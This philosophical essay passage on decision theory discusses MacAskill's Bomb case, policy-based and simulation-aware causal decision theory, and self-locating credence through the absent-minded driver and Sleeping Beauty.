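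Under CDT and EDT she pays the $100 and lives. Under FDT, she supposes that her decision function returns "left". The simulation would then have taken the left-hand box too, so the box would be empty and she would save $100. She therefore takes the box with the bomb in it. MacAskill thinks this is worse than anything CDT or EDT recommends. He argues that it violates a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*, under which an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of what each option will give her should choose the option that gives her most.

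A theory of policies arrives at this result by comparing how the policies do on average. A policy of taking the right-hand box costs the agent $100 every time. A policy of taking the left-hand box, even after reading the note, kills her with probability 10⁻²⁴. The second policy is better on average unless she would pay more than 100 × 10²⁴ = 10²⁶ dollars to avoid burning to death.

The result depends on what the simulation saw. If it saw no note, the agent could have a policy of taking the left-hand box unless a note reports a bomb in it. The simulation would then take the left-hand box, so there would almost certainly be no bomb, and on the rare occasion when there was one, she would pay the $100 and avoid it. MacAskill's result follows only if the predictor simulated what the agent would do after reading this very note.

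MacAskill uses the case against FDT, and it does not always apply to PCDT. If the predictor died before the agent's policy existed in any form, the bomb is not an effect of that policy, so under PCDT she takes the right-hand box. If the agent is a computer program and the predictor simulated her original code, the bomb is an effect of her policy. Under Barnett's rule, she then ignores the note and takes the left-hand box. The weaker rule, under which she ignores only what her policy influences, gives the same result.

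### Replies to the Bomb case

A defender of the policy view can say that people with a policy of taking the left-hand box almost never find a bomb in it. Nearly all of them save $100, and nearly everyone who reads such a note was going to pay. This is a good reason to want the policy beforehand. But it doesn't help someone who has the policy and is already reading the note, which is the situation MacAskill asks about.

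Another reply is that nobody should be certain of anything, so Guaranteed Payoffs never applies. MacAskill answers that an agent may be certain of her evidence, and that a similar principle could cover near-certainty. The second answer seems sufficient, since anyone who conditions on the note would still avoid the left-hand box despite a tiny doubt about the bomb.

A more effective objection is that Guaranteed Payoffs also rules out paying the driver once the hitchhiker is safely home, and leaving the thousand when an agent can see a million dollars in a transparent box. Both agents know exactly what they would lose. Anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay and the other agent should leave the thousand must therefore reject the principle. They can still think it wrong to take the bomb, because the cases differ in what the agent has gained from the policy she follows.

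| Case | What she has observed | Cost of following the policy | What she could expect without the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit's hitchhiker | She is home | The reward | To die in the desert |
| Transparent boxes | The million is there | $1,000 | To find only the thousand |
| Curious Benefactor | The coin landed tails | $5 | To keep her $5 |
| Bomb | There is a bomb in the left-hand box | Her life | To lose $100 and live |

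In the first two cases she is better off than she would have been without the policy, even after giving up the money it requires. In the last two the policy has only made her worse off. Gauthier's later test for honouring commitments divides the cases the same way. Under that test, the hitchhiker pays the driver and the one-boxer leaves the thousand, but an agent does not pay the Curious Benefactor or take the bomb.

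Gauthier also allowed gains on other occasions to make up for a loss, so an agent who expected to meet many curious benefactors might pay this one. MacAskill's agent cannot reason this way, because she will be dead and no other predictor exists.

Drawing the line here costs the agent money. If she will take the right-hand box once she has read the note, the predictor expects this, so she finds a bomb and pays $100. An agent who refuses the Curious Benefactor after tails gets nothing from him after heads, which makes her policy worth about half a million dollars less. A defender of UDT can say that an agent unwilling to give up this money should also accept the tiny risk of burning, because the same calculation supports both policies.

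### Acting from where one stands

PCDT keeps CDT's idea that a means is worth what it brings about, but treats the policy as the means. The hitchhiker's policy did bring her home. But after the Curious Benefactor's coin has landed tails, neither the agent's act nor her policy will bring about anything she wants. The reason for paying is that the policy would have brought her a million dollars if the coin had landed heads.

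The $5 can be compared to a fire insurance premium, which is not wasted just because the house never burns down, except that the Curious Benefactor collects the $5 after the agent knows she has nothing to claim. A homeowner pays her premium while she is still uncertain whether there will be a fire, and CDT can recommend that she do so.

An agent can also choose a policy in PCDT's way but condition on everything she has observed. She one-boxes when the box is opaque, keeps her $5, and avoids the bomb. But she takes both boxes when they are transparent, and would pay up to $979,000 for a blindfold that stops her seeing what is in them. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver leaves her in the desert because he predicts that she won't pay him once she is safe.

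## Allowing that one may be the simulation

Most of the amendments so far change CDT's formula. A more conservative one keeps the formula but allows that the agent may not be the woman on the street on Monday. If the psychologist made his prediction by simulating that woman in detail, the agent may be the simulation, in which case her choice causes the prediction.

### The argument for one-boxing

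Radford Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, starts by asking how anybody could predict the choice so well. Any of a person's memories might affect what she does, so he thinks the predictor would have to measure her brain precisely and simulate her mental processes on a very powerful computer. The simulation would be conscious on a functionalist view, which holds that anything that works as a mind does is a mind. The agent then could not know whether she was the simulation or the original.

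Neal had written a paper on the idea twenty years earlier, but the journal *Mind* rejected it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reached the idea independently in a November 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*. He imagines someone who remembers a summer camp, counts the letters in a few names connected with it, and takes one box because the total is odd. Aaronson argues that whoever can predict this choice can predict anything else about the person, and so must be running a copy of her.

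To apply CDT, let s be the agent's credence that she is the simulation. Suppose that, whether she is the simulation or the woman on the street, she wants the woman on the street to end up with as much money as possible. Suppose also that the psychologist always acts on what the simulation does.

- If she is the simulation, refusing the bill puts $1,000,000 in the woman's account and accepting it puts nothing there. Whatever the woman herself does on Monday, the difference is $1,000,000.
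- If she is the woman on the street, she can no longer affect the account, and refusing the bill costs her $1,000.

So

EU(one-boxing) − EU(two-boxing) = 1,000,000s − 1,000(1 − s),

which is positive when s is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. If she thinks the two possibilities equally likely, one-boxing is better by $499,500, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, also calculate. An imperfect predictor hardly changes the threshold. Neal suggests that the simulation might be accurate but the predictor's assistant careless. If the assistant gets one payment in a hundred wrong, the simulation's choice makes a difference of $980,000 on average, and s has to be above 1/981.

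Under functional decision theory (FDT), the agent's choice determines both the prediction and her act, whereas here it determines only one of them, and she doesn't know which. A reader of *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a forum post that makes the same argument, objected that this approach still lets a present choice affect an earlier one. Neal answered that there are two people making two decisions, and that a causal decision theorist can accept uncertainty about which person she is. For example, someone may know that she descends from a famous person without knowing whether she is a grandchild or a great-grandchild. This answer seems right, since every arrow in the causal graph runs forward in time.

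Nozick strengthened the case for two-boxing by imagining a friend who can see into both boxes and would certainly advise taking both. Neal replies that the friend may not be there, if the predictor has simulated only the agent, and that a friend who understood the situation would advise taking one box. But the friend would advise this only if he, too, thought he might be part of a simulation. If he knows he is standing on a real street, he knows he is advising the real woman and should tell her to take the bill.

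### Whether the simulation could tell

The argument requires that the simulation cannot tell that it is a simulation. Aaronson notes that pinching herself won't help the agent, because her simulated double would do the same and feel the same thing. But the psychologist may have to simulate much more than her brain. If she knows that his computer can represent only a bare room, and she is standing on a busy street, she knows that she is real and should take the thousand dollars. Aaronson accepts that the predictor would have to simulate any part of her surroundings that might affect her choice.

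What the simulation sees matters most when both boxes are transparent. To find out what the agent would do on seeing a million, the psychologist has to show the simulation a million. Seeing a million then doesn't prove to the agent that she is real, so she can leave the thousand without having to avoid looking or ignore her evidence. For the same reason, she would pay the Curious Benefactor if he simulates her, since the coin that landed tails may be a simulated coin. If the psychologist shows the simulation an empty box instead, an agent who sees a million can tell that she is real, and takes both boxes. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* likewise treats the predictor's method of simulation as something that can change the reasoning about the case under causal and evidential theories.

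In games between computer programs that can read each other's code, a simulation can have different evidence from the original. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), a program called TitForTatBot simulates its opponent playing against CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and copies the opponent's simulated move. An opponent might therefore be in TitForTatBot's simulation if it finds itself playing CooperateBot, but not if it finds itself playing TitForTatBot.

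Suppose that the payoffs are those of Spohn's prisoner's dilemma, and that the opponent aims to maximize the real program's score. If it is in the simulation, cooperating makes TitForTatBot cooperate, which raises that score by 2. If it is really playing CooperateBot, cooperating lowers the score from 3 to 2. If s is its credence that it is simulated, cooperation is better when 2s > 1 − s, that is, when s is above one third. In Newcomb's problem a credence of 0.1 per cent was enough because a million dollars is so much more than a thousand. When the payoffs are less lopsided, the agent needs a substantial reason to think that she is simulated.

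### Whose money the agent wants

The calculation in Newcomb's problem assumed that the agent cares about the woman on the street even if the agent is a simulation of her. Neal makes this a condition, requiring that the simulation either have sympathy for the real person or have meant to give the money to charity anyway. Aaronson, answering a reader, assumes that the simulation's goal is to maximise the real person's earnings. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* admits that the argument may fail at this assumption.

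A perfect copy of the agent's desires may not satisfy this condition. If she wants a million dollars to go to a particular person, identified by name and address, then the simulation wants the same person to have it. But if she wants the money for herself, the simulation wants it for *itself*, and will never receive it. Suppose that the simulation gets nothing it wants from either choice. An agent who cares only about herself then knows that her choice matters to her only if she is real, and in that case accepting the bill is better by $1,000, so she two-boxes whatever s is.

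Very little concern for the real woman would change this. If the simulation values a dollar for the real woman w times as much as she would value it for herself, one-boxing is better when 1,000,000ws > 1,000(1 − s). At s = ½, w must be above 0.001. Most people probably care at least that much about someone who shares their memories and plans, but a theory of instrumental rationality cannot require them to, since it takes their ends as given.

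Concern for the other person matters more in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where both players are real and each can gain money. Suppose the twins sit in identical rooms and neither can tell which twin she is. Whichever she is, defecting gets her an extra $1,000 and doesn't affect the other twin's choice, so a selfish agent defects. If she wanted the money to go to, for example, the twin in the left-hand room, and thought she was equally likely to be in either room, cooperating would be better by $499,500. But if she was in the right-hand room, she would be giving up her own money for her sister's benefit.

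So this amendment separates Newcomb's problem from the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Lewis thought were the same problem. CDT's formula treats a predictor and a fellow prisoner alike when the agent knows who she is. When she is unsure, the two cases differ because a fellow prisoner has winnings of his own, while a simulation in a predictor's computer has none.

### Predictors who do not simulate

A reader of Aaronson's post doubted that predicting a person's behaviour requires a complete emulation of her. Aaronson replied that he was *defining* a complete emulation as anything that can predict her behaviour. The doubt remains, because a definition can't establish that the predictor's model has thoughts. Unless it has thoughts, the agent doesn't have to wonder whether she is the model. The reader then objected that the predictor has to forecast only which box she takes, and might need to model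 only a small part of her brain. Aaronson answered this objection better, saying that she could base her choice on any memory she likes. But few people choose that way, and a predictor can be right 99 times in 100 even if it can't foresee what those few will do. The reader added that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether someone had read it and agreed.

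Neal says that anyone who wants to treat Newcomb's problem as a paradox should at least suggest how a predictor could be so accurate without simulation or backward causation. This is a fair demand for a predictor who almost never errs, but less fair for one who is right 60 per cent of the time, which is already enough to make causal and evidential calculations disagree. Barnett's psychologist may also have relied on a gene or on Rorschach tests, neither of which involves simulating someone who faces the choice. Or, if the agent is a computer program, the psychologist might have proved a theorem about its output without running it. In all these cases s is close to 0 and CDT recommends two-boxing.

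An agent who doesn't know the psychologist's method may still one-box. Let c be her credence that he ran a conscious simulation, and suppose that if he did, she is equally likely to be the simulation or the original. Then s is c/2, and she should one-box if c is above about 0.2 per cent. Whether that credence is reasonable depends on the details of the case. Neal says that the necessary brain measurements and simulations are far beyond current ability and perhaps impossible in principle, so someone who meets a psychologist with a questionnaire can reasonably put c much lower.

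Cooper and colleagues mention a way to do without the simulation. Perhaps whether an agent identifies with something should depend only on how that thing behaves or functions, in which case she should treat an accurate prediction as if it were a copy of her. But if the prediction is a line in a notebook, it is hard to see what she would be uncertain about, since she is having thoughts and the line is not.

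### The absent-minded driver

Game theorists were studying agents who don't know their location long before anyone applied the idea to simulations. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein 1997) describes a driver who is planning her trip home from a bar. To get home, which is worth 4 to her, she has to leave the highway at the second exit. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if she passes both exits she will spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when she reaches one she won't remember whether she has already passed another.

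She cannot plan to continue at the first exit and turn off at the second, because she cannot tell them apart. If she always turns off, she gets 0, and if she always continues, she gets 1. But she can randomise. If she continues with probability p at each exit, her plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it is worth 4/3.

Now she comes to an exit. Under her plan, she always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, so Piccione and Rubinstein assign a credence of 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5 to her being at the first. If she uses this credence to reconsider her whole plan, she will want to continue with probability 1/3 instead of 2/3. They find it paradoxical that she would change her plan although she has learned nothing unexpected.

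The conflict disappears if she treats her choice at the other exit as somebody else's. She then asks only what to do now, and assumes that she continues with probability 2/3 at any other exit. If she is at the first exit and continues, she will reach the second, where she can expect 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2. Hence

EU(continuing) = 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

EU(turning off) = 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5.

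CDT evaluates acts in this way, and since the two options are equally good, it permits her plan. But it does not recommend the plan over any other way of choosing now, since always continuing or always turning off would also seem to be worth 8/5 at this exit. The plan passes the same kind of test as Jeffrey's ratifiable acts, because she has no reason to depart from it if she expects to follow it.

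Piccione and Rubinstein proved that the best plan always passes this test in problems of this kind. Newcomb's problem with a simulation is one, because the agent decides twice and cannot tell the occasions apart. Their theorem assumes that the agent has the same preferences on every occasion, and a selfish simulation violates this assumption. Game theorists now call a plan that passes the test a CDT equilibrium. According to *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), every game with imperfect recall has at least one. Lambert, Marple and Shoham prove existence results for related equilibria with several players in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (2018). *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) connects this research to recent work on games in which one player can simulate another.

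### Dividing credence among copies

The theorem holds only if the agent assigns her credences by *thirding*, a term that comes from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty will wake once if a fair coin lands heads. If it lands tails, she will wake twice, and a drug will make her forget the first time. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? "Halfers" answer 1/2, because she knew all along that she would wake. "Thirders" answer 1/3, because if the experiment were repeated many times, a third of her awakenings would follow heads. Neal considers the arguments for 1/3 conclusive.

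In general, a thirder's credence that she is in a given position is the expected number of times she is in that position, divided by the expected number of times she is in any position that seems the same to her. The driver's credence of 3/5 follows this rule. A halfer driver would first divide her credence between the possible trips, and then divide each trip's share evenly between the exits on that trip. Her credence that she is at the first exit would be 2/3. Continuing would then be worth 5/3 and turning off 4/3, so CDT would reject the best plan.

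Cooper and colleagues show how the same question arises in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin. On tails he simulates the agent and fills the box or leaves it empty according to what the simulation does, and on heads he decides at random whether to fill it. He is then right 75 per cent of the time. A thirder's credence that she is the simulation is 1/3, and a halfer's is 1/4. With the usual stakes, both are far above the threshold.

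To see when the difference matters, suppose that the transparent box holds $400,000. A plan of one-boxing is worth $750,000, and a plan of two-boxing is worth $250,000 + $400,000 = $650,000. For a thirder, one-boxing is better when she has to choose, by

1/3 × 1,000,000 − 2/3 × 400,000 ≈ $66,667.

For a halfer, taking one box is worse by 3/4 × 400,000 − 1/4 × 1,000,000 = $50,000, so a halfer who follows CDT takes both boxes. She does worse on average than she would under her own best plan.

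Thirding works because it weights each occasion by how often the agent can expect to face it. If she shifts her plan slightly towards some act, the plan's value changes by the sum of the effects on all these occasions. CDT calculates the same sum, divided by the expected number of occasions. In the driver's case, continuing beats turning off by (4 − 6p)/(1 + p), where 4 − 6p is the rate at which her plan's value changes with p, and 1 + p is the number of exits she can expect to reach. Since 1 + p is positive, the advantage of continuing always has the same sign as that rate.

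An agent who follows EDT needs different credences. She treats her choices on other occasions as varying with this one, so thirding would count their effects twice. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), therefore pair CDT with thirding and EDT with a form of halving. Rachael Briggs (2010) and Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) examine which of these pairings protect an agent from sets of bets that guarantee a loss.

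Nick Bostrom objects mainly that the assumption behind thirding makes people too confident in theories that imply many observers. If the agent thinks there is one chance in a million that the psychologist ran a billion simulations of her, and that otherwise he ran none, thirding makes her 99.9 per cent confident that she is one of them. This looks absurd, but it may do little harm to her decisions. If the psychologist relies on one simulation picked at random, each has only one chance in a billion of affecting the account. This cancels out the large number of simulations, so she should one-box only if her original credence that he ran them was above 0.1 per cent.

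### Worse plans that also pass

With thirding, CDT always endorses the best plan, but it may endorse others too. As Cooper and colleagues report, Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that CDT with thirding endorses a plan exactly when no small shift towards any act would raise the plan's value at a positive rate. The best plan meets this condition, but so can a plan that is better than similar plans without being the best overall, or one that is worse than similar plans.

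Cooper and colleagues give an example in which all three occur. Dorothea and her twin Theodora have robbed a bank. Dorothea decides once whether to cooperate. Theodora decides twice, without remembering the first occasion, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 0 if only Dorothea does, and 2 if neither does. On each occasion, Theodora behaves as if she had simulated Dorothea three times and then followed the majority with probability 5/6. That makes six simulations and one real Dorothea, so a thirder in Dorothea's position has a credence of 6/7 that she is a simulation. If she cares about the real Dorothea's payoff, three plans pass the test:

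| Probability of cooperating | Value of the plan |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last plan is the best available and the middle one is the worst. If Dorothea expects to follow the worst plan, CDT gives her no reason to change it.

MacAskill's Bomb case also has more than one solution if the predictor simulated the agent reading the note. Suppose the agent wants the real woman to live, whether she herself is real or simulated. If she expects to pay the $100, the simulation and the real woman both read such a note, and she thinks she is equally likely to be either. Taking the left-hand box would save the real woman $100 if the agent is the simulation but kill her if the agent is real, so the agent pays.

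But if she expects to take the left-hand box, the real woman will almost never find a bomb there. As a thirder, she then concludes from the note that she is almost certainly the simulation. So she takes the left-hand box, because taking the other would put a bomb in the left-hand one for the real woman to find and take. CDT endorses both plans, and which one she follows depends on which box she already expects to take. MacAskill would object that he stipulated a real agent who knows about the bomb. A real woman who reads the note and reasons in the second way burns to death because she mistakes herself for the simulation.

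### Treating every dependence as a simulation

Cooper and colleagues also ask whether the method works when nobody runs a simulation. They treat anything whose behaviour varies with the agent's plan as if it sampled her choices and responded to them. If the dependence is too complicated for any finite number of samples to reproduce, they use closer and closer approximations, or match only the effects of small changes in her plan. When the dependence is smooth enough for this last method (that is, differentiable), the best plan always passes CDT's test.

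The agent's credences are then no longer ordinary beliefs about where she is. Theodora's behaviour fits three simulations on each occasion, but it fits four equally well if she ignores one. Dorothea's credence that she is the real Dorothea is 1/7 in the first model and 1/9 in the second, and no fact makes either figure correct. The same plans pass the test in both models, so the choice between them does no practical harm. But if Dorothea knows that Theodora has never simulated anyone, her only reason to think she might be a simulation is that thinking so leads to good plans.

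In some problems where a small change in the agent's plan can make something else's behaviour jump, the only best plan also fails the test. Cooper and colleagues prove this for every way of assigning self-locating credence that meets two modest conditions: the agent must give some credence to being each exact copy of herself that might exist, and none to being in a situation that has no chance of arising.

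In these results, the best plan is the one that would be the best news, so the method makes CDT agree with an evidential theory of plans. Cooper and colleagues leave open how the dependence arises, so it does not matter whether the psychologist used a simulation or a gene. Their definitions do not exclude the smoking lesion either. If the agent regards her plan as evidence about whether she has the lesion, she can treat the lesion as another thing that samples her choices, and CDT will then endorse giving up smoking.
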